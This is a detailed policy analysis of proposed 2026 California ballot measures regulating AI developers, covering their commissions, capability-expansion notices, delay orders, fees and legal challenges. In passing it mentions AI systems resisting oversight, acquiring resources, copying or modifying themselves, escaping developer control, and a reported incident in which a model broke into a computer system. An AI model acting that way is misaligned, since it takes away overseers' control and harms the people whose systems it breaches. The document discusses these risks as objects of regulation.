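The proponent of the CANI measure, Poornima Ramarao, is the mother of the late OpenAI whistleblower Suchir Balaji. The measure's text does not name OpenAI, but the campaign did. In its first version, the measure applied to nonprofits with more than $1 billion in assets and a stated mission of scientific or technological research for the benefit of humanity. Ballotpedia's *California Oversight of Nonprofit Scientific and Technological Research Organizations Initiative (2026)* describes a Charitable Research Oversight Board of seven to nine members within the state's Department of Justice. The members would include a Nobel laureate, two professors, up to two former employees of an organisation the board oversaw, and three people who had written proposals for how such organisations could best fulfil their missions.

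The board could have reversed any conversion from nonprofit to for-profit made since 1 January 2024, including OpenAI's. The measure would also have created a "charitable encumbrance", a permanent restriction requiring anyone who later held a research charity's assets, including a company, to use them for the original charitable purpose. That might have meant that technology OpenAI developed under the nonprofit could never be used mainly to enrich shareholders.

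On 5 January Ramarao replaced this with a 52-page text. It dropped the express power to reverse past conversions, although CalMatters was still describing that power four days later. *California Charitable Assets Protection Act* (Ramarao, 2026) now proposed a seven-member Charitable Trust Oversight Board. The governor and four other elected state officials would appoint its members, mainly from a list of vetted experts. A court could still rescind deals that violated the new law, but OpenAI had closed its restructuring before any such law existed. The new version would have left the company's structure in place and tightened the nonprofit's control over it.

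Much of the text fits the agreement that OpenAI reached with Attorney General Bonta in October. Commitments like those in the agreement would become legal duties, with penalties of up to $5 million per violation. At least three-quarters of the nonprofit's directors would have to be independent of the company, and no more than one person could sit on both the nonprofit's and the company's boards. Because the two boards overlapped heavily, most of the Foundation's directors would have had to leave one or the other within 18 months of the state board's first regulations. The nonprofit could not give up control of the company without a court's approval. The company would also need the state board's consent before materially expanding its technological capabilities.

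The heaviest sanction was a "recapture fee" for serious breaches, such as giving up control without approval. The company would owe at least the market value of the nonprofit's shares and control rights, which for OpenAI meant roughly $130 billion or more. It is unclear whether the state could have collected this from OpenAI. Ramarao applied the fee to companies that already had agreements with the Attorney General, but she also based it on a promise to pay, which OpenAI had never made.

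Any California resident could also sue to enforce the measure after giving 60 days' notice, unless the state was already pursuing the case. A successful plaintiff would keep 25 to 50 percent of the penalties. The Legislative Analyst's Office estimated in *A.G. File No. 2025-032* (2026) that the state would spend from several million to tens of millions of dollars a year, and possibly more than $100 million, mostly covered by fees and penalties. It also doubted whether every provision was constitutional.

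CANI still had to pay for signatures. Its campaign website carried an open letter asking Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos, the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin and other rich people for money. The appeal to Musk, whom OpenAI suspected of secretly funding the group, suggests that CANI did not yet have enough money from any source for a petition drive. It also shows that the group was willing to take his money.

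### Oldham's two filings

Oldham filed his measures on the same day as Ramarao, and the three measures have consecutive file numbers. He called the Public Benefit measure the California Public Benefit AI Accountability Act and the AI Safety Commission measure the California AI Worker Protection Act. The second title refers to the measure's provisions for people who lose their jobs to AI. He had amended that measure as well by early January. The deadline for changes to all three was about 5 January, the date of Ramarao's rewrite.

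Ramarao's new text and Oldham's AI Safety Commission measure both provided for state review of "capability expansion". Ballotpedia had used that term to describe Oldham's measure in December, but its summary of Ramarao's first version does not mention such a review. CalMatters grouped the CANI measure with the Public Benefit measure because both targeted conversions like OpenAI's and invited the public to compete with ideas for how AI could help humanity. Since the Attorney General posts initiatives online, either proponent could have borrowed from the other when amending. Borrowing would not explain why they filed on the same day, but a shared date is weak evidence of cooperation when dozens of campaigns are working towards the same election.

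Little was known about Oldham, who had no political experience and no visible organisation. By contrast, Steyer ran a well-known nonprofit, Hiltachk was acting for OpenAI, and Ramarao had the support of CANI and a law firm. Wolffe identified Oldham only by where he lived, and CalMatters summarised his proposals without naming him. Oldham did not answer early press requests, and AI safety advocates declined to assess proposals from someone they did not know.

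Their caution made sense even though the texts were public. OpenAI had just shown that a company could file an initiative through a lawyer to defeat someone else's. Praising Oldham's measures might have helped an unknown backer, or lent credibility to a badly drafted proposal that opponents could use against AI regulation in general. Supporters also could not count on him to see the campaign through, since he alone could withdraw both measures. By 22 February he had been free to collect signatures for more than two weeks, and nobody had publicly offered to pay for them.

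## The measure to create an AI Safety Commission

Oldham's AI Safety Commission measure would have required large AI developers to notify a new state commission before making their systems more powerful, and would have let the commission delay some of them. On 5 January, Oldham replaced his December filing with the 28-page *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (2026), which the state cleared for signatures.

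Oldham justified the measure by comparing AI companies to polluters. He argued that the companies keep the profits from automation while workers lose income and taxpayers pay for social services, so the companies should pay for the harm. His emphasis seems to have changed in January, when he wrote that the companies' obligations were "not extraction of benefits". Wolffe had described the December versions of Oldham's two measures as requiring that workers share in AI companies' benefits. The Commission could impose an obligation on a company only if the obligation had an "essential nexus" to harm caused by the company's own systems and was roughly proportional to that harm. The US Supreme Court applies the same two conditions to what governments may demand in return for a building permit. Oldham presumably borrowed them to make it harder for companies to argue that the state was taking their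 property.

### Which companies it covered

A company came under the measure if it met all three of these tests:

- California operations: it does its frontier AI research mainly in the state, or has at least 100 people there who work chiefly on frontier AI.
- Scale: it meets at least two of six conditions, which are a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, more than $500 million a year spent on AI research, more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI products, a training run of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and more than 500 AI staff worldwide.
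- Capability: it develops, or alone controls, a system powerful enough to pose a material risk of the harms listed in the measure.

The scale test would have left out a small startup with a very capable model, and the location test a company that served millions of Californians from elsewhere but employed few researchers in the state. Oldham also exempted models whose developers had published the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, under a licence that let anyone use and change them. A developer cannot shut down copies that other people hold. But a developer would still have needed an assessment before publishing the weights.

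The Commission would define the capability threshold and review it at least once a year. Until it had defined the threshold, a system would meet it if the system took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, passed at least three of five professional examinations (law, medicine, accounting, engineering and financial analysis), or worked on complex tasks for more than 48 hours without human intervention. This interim rule would last at most 150 days after the Commission began work, and the Commission would have 180 days from the measure's effective date to begin. If voters had approved the measure on 3 November 2026, the interim rule could have lasted until the end of September 2027. Companies that had registered under the interim rule would stay covered even if the Commission missed its deadline.

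### What a protection plan had to address

Each company would have to maintain a protection plan, public except for trade secrets, showing how it would prevent, reduce or pay for harm in five categories:

- job losses, including lost income and the cost of moving to new work;
- safety risks, such as physical injury, biological threats, cyberattacks and damage to infrastructure;
- loss of human control, for instance over systems that resist oversight or acquire resources on their own;
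- manipulation of elections, public debate or government decisions;
- excessive concentration of economic, political or informational power.

Oldham set the most detailed limits on the jobs category. Before ordering a company to pay for lost jobs, the Commission would need substantial evidence that people in California had lost work, or were reasonably certain to, because of the company's systems or systems of similar capability. The causal link could not be remote, and the company would owe no more than its share. If the company had paid in advance for job losses that did not occur within three years, it would get the money back.

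These conditions would have been hard to meet. An employer that cuts staff may have bought several AI products, lost customers and moved work abroad in the same year. Because the measure referred to systems of similar capability, the Commission would not have had to trace each layoff to a particular brand, but it would still have had to estimate each developer's share. A company could then have asked a court to review afresh whether its obligation was proportionate. A company could also have met its obligations by providing AI services that did as much good as money would. A displaced worker might have received free use of an AI tutor instead of a payment.

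Oldham gave companies much less guidance on the other categories. On concentration of power, for example, they had to "maintain distributed governance" and avoid deployments that created dangerous concentration, but the text gave no way to measure this. The Commission was to fill such gaps by publishing safe harbours, meaning specific methods that would automatically count as compliance.

### What counted as a capability expansion

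A capability expansion was any increase in a system's abilities, deployment or autonomy that materially raised the risk of harm in one of the five categories. The Commission would write detailed criteria. Until then, any of these would count:

- training or deploying a system that used more than 10²⁶ operations, or 50 percent more than the company's previous best system, whichever was lower;
- improving by 20 percent or more on MMLU, HumanEval, MATH or GSM8K, four standard tests of AI models, or on successors that the Commission named;
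- reaching more than five million new California users within six months;
- entering certain fields in California for the first time, including medical diagnosis, legal and financial advice, weapons and law enforcement;
- letting a system run for more than 24 hours without a human check;
- enabling a system to modify or copy itself, or to engage in recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs more capable AI;
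- removing or materially weakening safety measures.

The benchmark trigger stops working once a model does well. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects, has a maximum score of 100 percent. Oldham did not specify whether the 20 percent gain was relative to the old score or in percentage points. If the old score is *s*, a relative gain is possible only when

1.2 × *s* ≤ 100, so *s* ≤ 83.3,

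and a gain of 20 points is possible only when *s* is 80 or less. A company whose last model scored 90 percent would need 108 percent on the first reading and 110 percent on the second. A regulator could try to rescue the trigger by counting a 20 percent cut in errors, which would take the same model from 90 to 92 percent, but "performance improvements" is an odd way to describe that. The Commission could also name harder tests, though only once it existed.

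The computing trigger would have limited the damage. Because the lower figure applied, a company that had already passed 10²⁶ operations would have had to give notice of every later model above that threshold, even one half the size of its predecessor. The benchmark trigger would have mattered mainly for models that improved through better methods and used little computing power.

A broader exemption would have let a company skip the notice if it reasonably determined, and recorded in writing, that a change did not materially increase risk in any category. The Commission could audit that judgement later, but a mistake would be a violation only if the company had acted in bad faith.

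### From notice to delay

Seven commissioners would run the reviews. The Governor would appoint three, subject to Senate confirmation. The Attorney General would appoint two, and the Senate Rules Committee and the Speaker of the Assembly would appoint one each. Current employees of covered companies could not serve, and commissioners could not work for a covered company for five years after leaving the commission.

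Companies would have to register within 90 days of the measure taking effect, or within 60 days of first meeting the tests if that came later. They could continue their existing operations. The Commission would then examine each company's protection plan and certify the company for a year if it met "Demonstrated Best Practices" in all five categories. These were practices that at least one covered company had successfully adopted and that others of similar size could feasibly copy.

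A certified company had to give 14 days' notice of a capability expansion and could then go ahead unless the Commission issued an emergency order. An uncertified company had to give 45 days' notice, assess the possible harms itself and commit to reducing them. The Commission could prepare its own harm assessment, but the company had 15 days to answer the draft, which left the Commission about 30 days for its own work. If the Commission did not respond in time, the expansion could proceed.

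Otherwise, the Commission could issue a delay order of up to 180 days. A company that received one on the last day of the notice period would wait up to 225 days in all. It could shorten the wait by fixing the problems listed in the order, and the Commission would have 30 days to rule on the fix. The text also allowed the Commission to "object" to an expansion, but did not specify whether an objection could stop a company from expanding when the conditions for a delay order were not met.

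Emergency orders would have a separate standard and would also apply to certified companies. To issue one, the Commission would need substantial evidence of a "clear and present danger" of catastrophic harm, of imminent loss of human control, or of a company actively circumventing required safety controls. An order would take effect immediately and expire within 14 days, unless the Commission held a hearing and extended it for up to 60 days. The initial definition of catastrophic harm would cover events that had happened or were imminently likely, such as ten deaths, 100 hospitalizations, a day-long loss of essential services for 100,000 residents, or tampering with the state's election systems.

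After Oldham's amendment, the Commission could have stopped AI model development only briefly and only with evidence of imminent danger. A longer delay did not depend on catastrophic risk. CalMatters (2026), published four days after the amendment, reported instead that the Commission could "slow or stop AI model development" if its members suspected a catastrophic risk.

### The comparative rule and calls for a pause

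To issue an ordinary delay order, the Commission had to find that an uncertified company's plan was materially inadequate, that this created a material risk of harm, and that at least one certified company had shown that better practices were feasible at a comparable scale. It also had to find that a delay was necessary to stop the company from getting ahead of certified competitors with better protections.

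Oldham ruled out delay orders that would hold back every covered company, and barred delaying a company over a weakness in an area where no company had done better. For example, suppose Company A is certified and regularly tests whether its staff can shut down its models. Company B, which is uncertified and about the same size, does no such tests and gives notice of a more powerful system. The Commission could delay B and cite A's tests as proof that B could do better. If A did no tests either, the Commission could not delay B for lacking them, however dangerous it considered the omission.

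The rule addresses a common complaint about competition in AI, that developers who spend time and money on safety lose to careless ones. Under Oldham's measure, a careful developer could keep working while a careless one caught up on safety. A company would also have struggled to argue that a requirement was impossible when a rival of the same size already met it.

However, the rule set no minimum standard. If every company neglected the same risk, the Commission could not use a delay order to make them address it. Certification made this problem worse because a company had to match the best practice in all five categories. If one developer led on human control and another on job losses, neither would qualify until it had matched the other. With no certified company to compare against, the Commission could not delay anyone. Companies that disliked the regime would therefore have had reason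 not to seek certification, though they would have given up the shorter notice period.

People who call for a pause in AI development usually want all the leading developers to stop together, because they fear the technology itself or because a company that stops alone loses its lead. Oldham's measure prohibited delaying the whole industry, but that clause applied only to delay orders, so the Commission might have been able to send an emergency order to every company at once. It would have needed evidence of imminent danger in each case, and a forecast that AI would become uncontrollable in a few years would not have been enough.

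California legislators have since gone further. In December 2026 State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, reports that it would limit how much computing power developers can use for some work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, describes a cap on the share of computing that goes to AI research, a waiting period before companies use new models for that research, and possibly limits on the pace of progress. Another bill, SB 11, would impose a moratorium. Mowshowitz supports SB 27 but wrote that it would have been well outside the range of acceptable opinion a year earlier. Oldham filed his measure, which took a milder approach, at about that earlier time.

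### Whether the measure required a licence

In December, Ballotpedia summarised Oldham's original text as giving the Commission power to "license AI companies" and to "process or deny capability expansion". Ballotpedia's page on the measure, which cites the text as of 3 December 2025, refers to "capability licenses". Neither summary explains how a company would have obtained a licence or on what grounds the Commission could have refused one.

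The amended January text uses certification, notice and delay instead of licensing. Under a licensing system, a company needs a licence before it may act, but the amended measure would have let an uncertified company continue operating, and expand if the Commission did not object. *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (Attorney General of California, 2026), the official summary, mentions notice and limits on expansion, but no licence. "Licensing" seems to fit the December version, not the one voters could have signed. Ballotpedia kept the old wording after the amendment and after Oldham withdrew the measure.

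Oldham kept one power that resembles licensing. The Commission could create a category of "high-risk" expansions that needed its advance approval, and its listed powers include approving expansions and attaching conditions to them. If it had put recursive self-improvement in that category, companies would have needed permission for it. The text gives no standard for refusing approval, and an expansion would have counted as approved if the Commission missed its deadline. A court might have had to decide whether the Commission could refuse approval to a certified company, or to every company, even though it could not have issued delay orders against them.

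According to Ballotpedia, the December text would also have distributed the governance of AI companies so that no single person had unilateral authority over AI systems. The January version calls for distributed governance but appears to have dropped the rule against unilateral authority.

The Attorney General's summary could have misled signers in a different way, because it said that the Commission could limit expansion "if company's safety plan is inadequate" but left out the requirement that a certified competitor had done better. A voter who wanted strict controls might have signed to give the Commission a power it could rarely have used.

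### Fees and penalties for an invented company

Take an invented company with $2 billion a year in revenue from California users. It would pay $5 million to register, the fee for any company with more than $1 billion in such revenue. It would also pay an annual assessment of up to 0.5 percent:

$2 billion × 0.005 = $10 million.

The registration fee counts towards the first assessment, so the company would pay at most $10 million in the first year, not $15 million. The measure would cap each assessment at $20 million, which a company would reach at $4 billion of California revenue.

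If the company defied a delay order, the Commission could fine it up to 20 percent of the California revenue it earned during the violation. For a 90-day violation, assuming that revenue arrives evenly over the year, the maximum would be

$2 billion × 90/365 × 0.20 ≈ $99 million.

A violation lasting a full year could cost $400 million. Fines this large would matter to most companies, but a developer might accept a fine of $99 million if releasing a model three months early were worth more. The formula also depended on current sales rather than danger, so a research company that had raised billions but had no revenue would owe nothing under the 20 percent formula for defying a delay order. A separate maximum of $50 million covered "other violations", but it might not have applied, because defying an order had its own penalty.

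Executives who knowingly authorised a violation, or knowingly failed to prevent one, could owe up to $1 million per violation and lose their pay for the period. The measure made it a felony to willfully defy an emergency order if doing so created a substantial risk of catastrophic harm, punishable by two to six years in prison. Lying to the Commission about a system's capabilities or safety carried the same sentence. Defying an ordinary delay order was not a crime. Residents, employees and public-interest groups could sue to stop a continuing violation after giving the company 30 days to correct it, but they could not claim damages.

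The Legislative Analyst's Office estimated in *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) that the Commission would cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, generally covered by fees, assessments and penalties. Four hypothetical companies each paying $10 million at the maximum rate would bring in $40 million. The state could also advance up to $10 million to set up the Commission, and the Commission would have to repay it with interest. The Office could not predict the effect on tax revenue, which would depend on whether companies moved research or investment elsewhere.

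### Comparison with SB 53

California already had a frontier AI law, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The full text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| | SB 53 | AI Safety Commission measure |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Companies that meet the California, scale and capability tests |
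| Harms | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident | Five categories, including job losses and concentration of power |
| Safety standard | The company publishes its own framework and must follow it | The best practice among covered companies, for those seeking certification |
| Before a new model | A public report no later than release | Notice to the Commission 14 or 45 days beforehand |
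| Power to delay | None | Up to 180 days, plus emergency orders |
| Safety incidents | A report to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No fixed duty to report, though the Commission could require reporting |

SB 53 is meant to produce evidence before the state commits to stricter rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes its logic as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government ways to check their claims. The paper warns that acting too early could entrench ineffective policies and that waiting could leave people exposed to serious risks. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that also rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

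Oldham's measure covered more kinds of harm and gave the state stronger powers, but SB 53 reaches further in some ways. It can apply to companies with no staff in California, and its definitions do not exempt models with published weights. It also requires large developers to assess the risks from models they use only internally and to send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually every three months.

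*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not apply to a hacking incident involving OpenAI. Most of the law's definitions of a reportable incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, so a model can break into a computer system without triggering a report. Oldham's measure would have required companies to plan for cybersecurity breaches and for systems acting outside their authorised limits, but it would not automatically have required them to report a breach.

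In November 2026 the Newsom administration recommended that the state go beyond SB 53. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists mandatory baseline standards, independent testing throughout development, and powers to order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement. Oldham had proposed emergency orders and state-certified evaluators almost a year earlier, but under the administration's plan the state would set the minimum standard itself. That would fix the main weakness of the comparative rule, because the regulator could act on a danger that every company neglected. Officials would also have to decide what counts as safe enough before any company had shown them.

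### Federal law, free speech and activity outside California

Opponents could have challenged the measure in court on several grounds, and Oldham tried to answer three of them in the text.

The most immediate was federal preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation on 11 December 2025, ten days after Oldham filed. Trump complained in a social media post that companies could not be expected to get "50 Approvals every time they want to do something" (quoted in Seyfarth, 2025). *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025) reported that the order directed the US Attorney General to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and that Congress had twice failed to pass a similar policy. An executive order does not override state law as an act of Congress can, so the task force would still have needed a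 legal basis for its lawsuits.

Oldham wrote that federal law would preempt the measure only if Congress expressly said so, or if a company could not obey both laws at once. California's voters cannot settle that question, because federal courts decide it. Those courts also strike down state laws that obstruct the purpose of a federal law. Oldham partly conceded this in the preceding paragraph, writing that the measure would not apply where it would "conflict with or frustrate" federal requirements. SB 53 has a more practical solution for incident reports, which is to let the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule.

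Congress could have ended the argument by passing a law. In June 2026 a bipartisan group of legislators released a draft on frontier AI called the Great American AI Act, which nobody had formally introduced at the time, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence legislative efforts increase across the US*. The draft would preempt some state laws but not those on how employers use AI at work, as Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* explains. Oldham's measure had provisions on jobs, but it regulated the companies that build AI rather than the employers that use it, so Oldham could not have counted on that exception.

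On free speech, Oldham argued that the measure regulated AI systems as commercial products, not the content they generate. He limited the category on democratic harm to deception and fake coordination connected with elections, and told courts to apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test, to any order that restricted speech because of its content. But the category itself is broader and includes manipulating "public discourse" through AI-generated content and "targeted persuasion", which could cover much lawful political advertising. For open models, the measure required an assessment before a company published its weights, but disclaimed any power to require approval for publishing information that the First Amendment protects. A developer who regarded weights as protected information could have relied on that disclaimer.

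The third objection was that one state would be regulating a worldwide industry. Oldham confined the Commission to work done in California and to systems offered to users there. Companies could comply by applying safeguards only to Californians. The Commission could not demand changes to training unless it took place in California on Californian infrastructure, or used data taken unlawfully from Californian users. Because the measure also covered work by California-based staff, a company with researchers in San Francisco and data centres in Texas could have faced a delay, but not an order to train its model differently.

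These concessions make the measure easier to defend in court but less useful against the most serious risks. A company can show a warning or block a feature for users in one state, but settings that apply only to Californians offer little protection if a model escapes its developer's control or helps someone make a biological weapon.

A company could also eventually have avoided the Oldham measure by moving enough researchers out of California, because the definition depended on having researchers there. The measure did require 90 days' notice before a company relocated its main research operations, and it let the Commission attach conditions when a company transferred important AI assets.

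Oldham expected that courts might strike down part of the text and named the provisions that should survive: registration, the Commission itself, the safety category and the enforcement powers. He did not name the section on certification, notice and delay.

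## The measure for nonprofit and public benefit AI companies

Oldham's other initiative, the Public Benefit measure, applied to fewer companies than the AI Safety Commission measure but would have given the state more control over them. A state commission would have had to approve how certain nonprofits and public benefit corporations that develop AI planned to keep their public promises, and to give its approval before they substantially expanded what their systems could do.

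### Turning a company's purpose into a plan

Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance the purpose in its charter against profit. That purpose may also be very broad. Anthropic's 2021 certificate of incorporation, which the software developer Willison (2026) quotes, commits the company to developing AI for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", a description that almost any useful product could meet.

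Oldham proposed that a regulator judge whether companies were keeping such promises. Each covered company would file a public benefit plan explaining how it would serve humanity or the public interest, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission Initiative (2026)*. The California Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-033* (2026) also lists safety, human oversight of AI systems, corporate governance and the concentration of power as subjects for the plans. The official summary for voters, the California Attorney General's *Initiative 25-0033* (2026), adds a duty to assist workers displaced by AI.

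Oldham's two measures dealt with many of the same problems but justified the companies' duties differently. The AI Safety Commission measure based them on harm that the state had to show a company's systems had caused, while the Public Benefit measure based them on the company's own promise. Neither official description mentions a need to trace job losses to a particular company's products, so the commission might have been able to demand help for workers whom a competitor's AI had replaced.

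The California Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission would have been an independent body within the state's Department of Justice, with seven appointed members who had specified expertise. Until the commission was fully operational, the department, which the Attorney General heads, would have exercised all of its powers. Under the AI Safety Commission measure, the Attorney General could only have registered companies, collected fees and sought emergency relief before that commission was operational.

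Every year the commission would have held a public competition for better ways to meet the plans' objectives and compared the companies' plans with one another. A teachers' union might have proposed that a company provide free AI tutoring in public schools, and the commission could have asked why the company's own plan offered less. The California Legislative Analyst's Office does not explain whether a winning proposal would have been binding. The commission could set standards for the plans, so it might have added the best ideas to those standards, and the companies' obligations could then have grown each year without a new law.

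The commission would also have overseen some governance practices and "material financial transactions", and made sure that companies used their assets for their stated public benefit. CalMatters, describing this measure together with the CANI measure, reported that companies would have to dedicate all their assets to the benefit of humanity. The Attorney General's summary does not include the word "all", which makes a large difference because investors in a public benefit corporation expect a return, and a company that had to devote everything it owned to the public would be close to a charity. Neither official description specifies whether the commission could have blocked a transaction or only reviewed it. Even a limited power to block would have gone beyond OpenAI's October 2025 agreement, which gave Attorney General Bonta advance notice of certain changes but no veto.

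Both official descriptions define the covered companies by their legal form and do not require that a company ever converted, so the measure could apply to Anthropic, which was never a nonprofit. CalMatters, however, linked the measure to conversions like OpenAI's.

### Permission to expand

According to the California Attorney General, companies would have needed the commission's approval before "substantially expanding AI system capabilities". The California Legislative Analyst's Office lists "unauthorized expansion of AI capabilities" among the crimes the measure would create. These provisions amount to a licensing system for more powerful AI.

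The amended AI Safety Commission measure generally treated a lack of response from the regulator as approval. If an understaffed commission took four months to reply to a developer that wanted to release a much more capable model, the developer could ordinarily have released it after 45 days at most. Under the Public Benefit measure, the developer would apparently have had to wait for the reply, unless the text set a deadline that the official descriptions omit.

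The official descriptions of the Public Benefit measure mention no comparative rule like the one that limited the AI Safety Commission's delay orders, so the Public Benefit commission could presumably have refused approval for a danger that every company had neglected, and could have refused every covered company at once. But Google and Meta, which are ordinary business corporations, would have remained free to continue. A general refusal would have held back the companies that had promised to serve the public and let their competitors overtake them.

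Besides granting approvals, the commission could have issued binding directives and emergency orders. CalMatters reported that the commission could shut down AI models, and an emergency order might well have had that effect. The California Legislative Analyst's Office does not describe what evidence the commission would have needed.

The difference between the measures probably arose in January 2026, when Oldham rewrote the AI Safety Commission measure and apparently left the Public Benefit measure unchanged. The Analyst's report on the first refers to an amended text, while its report on the second gives no amendment number. The December version of the AI Safety Commission measure also provided for licences, so Oldham may have started with two fairly strict systems and softened only the one that covered more companies.

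### Assessments, fines and prison terms

The Public Benefit measure would also have cost companies more, and its penalties were mostly heavier.

| | Public Benefit measure | AI Safety Commission measure, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Annual assessment | 1 to 2 percent of California gross revenue | Up to 0.5 percent of California revenue, with a maximum of $20 million |
| Company fines | From 5 percent of annual gross revenue for a first violation to 100 percent for one left uncorrected | Up to 20 percent of California revenue during the violation, for defying an order |
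| Executives' personal liability | Up to $10 million per violation | Up to $1 million per violation, plus loss of pay |
| Felonies | Up to five years in prison, with fines of up to $10 million or twice the gain | Two to six years in prison |
| Private lawsuits | Damages, within a set minimum and maximum | Court orders to stop a violation, but no damages |

The invented company from the previous section, with $2 billion a year in California revenue, would have owed between

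$2 billion × 0.01 = $20 million and $2 billion × 0.02 = $40 million

every year, compared with at most $10 million under the AI Safety Commission measure. The gap would have widened as the company grew. With $10 billion of California revenue, it would have owed $100 million to $200 million under the Public Benefit measure, assuming there was no maximum, and $20 million under the other.

The California Legislative Analyst's Office expected the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, so one company of this size might have paid for all of it. The state would probably have had to spend millions to tens of millions of dollars before the assessments came in.

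If voters had approved both of Oldham's measures, a company covered by both would have been regulated by two commissions and could have owed as much as $50 million a year on $2 billion of California revenue. Courts might have left both measures in force, because the AI Safety Commission measure has no clause on competing measures and a company could have obeyed both laws by getting approval from one commission and notifying the other.

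The Analyst's report bases the assessments on California gross revenue but the fines on "annual gross revenue", without mentioning California. If the invented company earned $8 billion worldwide, including the $2 billion from California, a 5 percent fine would be $400 million based on worldwide revenue or $100 million based on California revenue. Even the smaller fine is about as much as the AI Safety Commission could have charged the same company for defying a delay order for 90 days.

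The maximum fine, a full year's revenue, would have been $8 billion or $2 billion. Few companies could pay that and survive. The percentage rose the longer a violation went uncorrected, so the main purpose was presumably to make companies fix problems quickly. The federal and California constitutions prohibit excessive fines, and a court might have refused to enforce the maximum for anything less than a serious and deliberate violation.

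Executives would have been personally liable if they knowingly violated the measure, or knowingly caused or permitted a violation. Some willful misconduct, such as obstructing an investigation or expanding a system without permission, would have been a felony. An executive who was unsure whether an update counted as a substantial expansion would have had a strong personal reason to ask for approval. If many did so, reviewing minor updates would have left the commission less time for the models that most needed review.

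The measure also let a "broad group of individuals" sue for damages, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office. Guaranteed minimum damages make it worthwhile to sue over a small or hard-to-measure loss, and many such claims can cost a company more than a regulator's fine.

### Which companies it would have covered

The two official descriptions differ on which companies the measure would have covered. The Legislative Analyst's Office describes a "narrow category" of large companies that met tests for spending on computing, connection to California, and public benefit or nonprofit status, but does not give the spending threshold. The California Attorney General describes AI companies incorporated as public benefit corporations or nonprofits "under California law".

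Read literally, the Attorney General's wording excludes the best-known companies that the measure might cover. NYU Law's *2025 2026 Grunin Tepper Report* (2026) records that OpenAI's business is a Delaware corporation. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic are also Delaware corporations, although all three are based in San Francisco.

Another problem with the literal reading is that California's code defines a public benefit corporation as a kind of nonprofit, so the measure would have named nonprofits twice and left out for-profit companies. The Analyst's Office clearly had for-profit companies in mind, because it describes public benefit corporations as businesses that pursue a public benefit "alongside shareholder value".

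The Office's cost estimate also suggests a wider reading. To raise $20 million at the top rate of 2 percent, the commission would have needed to assess companies with a combined $1 billion in California revenue. Few if any AI developers incorporated in California as nonprofits or benefit corporations could have supplied that, yet the Office expected assessments to cover most of the costs. A test for connection to California also makes the most sense if the measure covered companies incorporated elsewhere. The Attorney General may have condensed a more complicated definition, since the title and summary are limited to 100 words, excluding the cost estimate.

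There is still a reason to read "under California law" literally. Courts generally apply the law of the state of incorporation to a company's internal affairs, such as directors' duties and shareholders' votes, so a California commission that supervised the governance of Delaware companies would have invited a legal challenge. Oldham could have avoided that challenge by covering only California corporations. But the commission would then have had almost no companies to regulate, so the wider reading is more likely. Whether the measure would have covered OpenAI or Anthropic remains uncertain.

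On the wider reading, it would probably have covered both, since each spends heavily on computing and has its main operations in California. This bears on OpenAI's later claim that the measure singled it out. OpenAI's restructuring had also made its business easier to cover. Until October 2025, the capped-profit subsidiary was a limited liability company, OpenAI Global, LLC, as a chart in *Public Benefit and Private Profit* (2025) shows. An LLC is neither a nonprofit nor a public benefit corporation, so a regulator might have had to act through the nonprofit at the top. The business became a public benefit corporation about five weeks before Oldham filed.

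The measure would not have covered Elon Musk's xAI on either reading, because xAI, which began in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, had given up that status by May 2024. Other companies would have had a reason to give up theirs too, since the measure placed no obligations on ordinary corporations with equally powerful models. Supporters could have answered that a company that attracts staff and goodwill by promising to serve the public should have to prove that it does, but that argument works only if the company cannot withdraw the promise when keeping it becomes expensive.

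OpenAI would have found it hard to leave because the Foundation could veto changes to its mission and the company had promised the California Department of Justice that it would stay in the state. Anthropic had made no such promise as part of a restructuring, but its shareholders would have had to vote to give up public benefit status. They might also have met resistance from the trust that helps choose its board, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026). A new AI company could have avoided the commission by incorporating as an ordinary business.

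## OpenAI's complaint of February 2026

OpenAI complained to the FPPC about Oldham and CANI on or about 23 February 2026, less than three weeks after the state had cleared their measures for signature gathering. According to press accounts, Brian Hauck, a lawyer for OpenAI, signed the complaint. OpenAI asked the agency to investigate Oldham's connections in the technology industry and accused CANI of failing to report likely contributions.

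The complaint does not appear to be public. The New York Post reported on it, Politico interviewed Oldham, and SFist summarised both. These accounts describe people and connections but no exhibits, and OpenAI may have given the agency evidence that reporters did not mention. If the FPPC received the complaint that Monday, its rules required it to send Oldham a copy by 26 February and to tell OpenAI by 9 March what it intended to do.

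The allegations in the February 2026 complaint concerned ballot initiatives, so they fall under the campaign rules. OpenAI's July 2025 complaint against CANI, by contrast, was about lobbying. No account suggests that anyone used the ballot measures to bargain with legislators.

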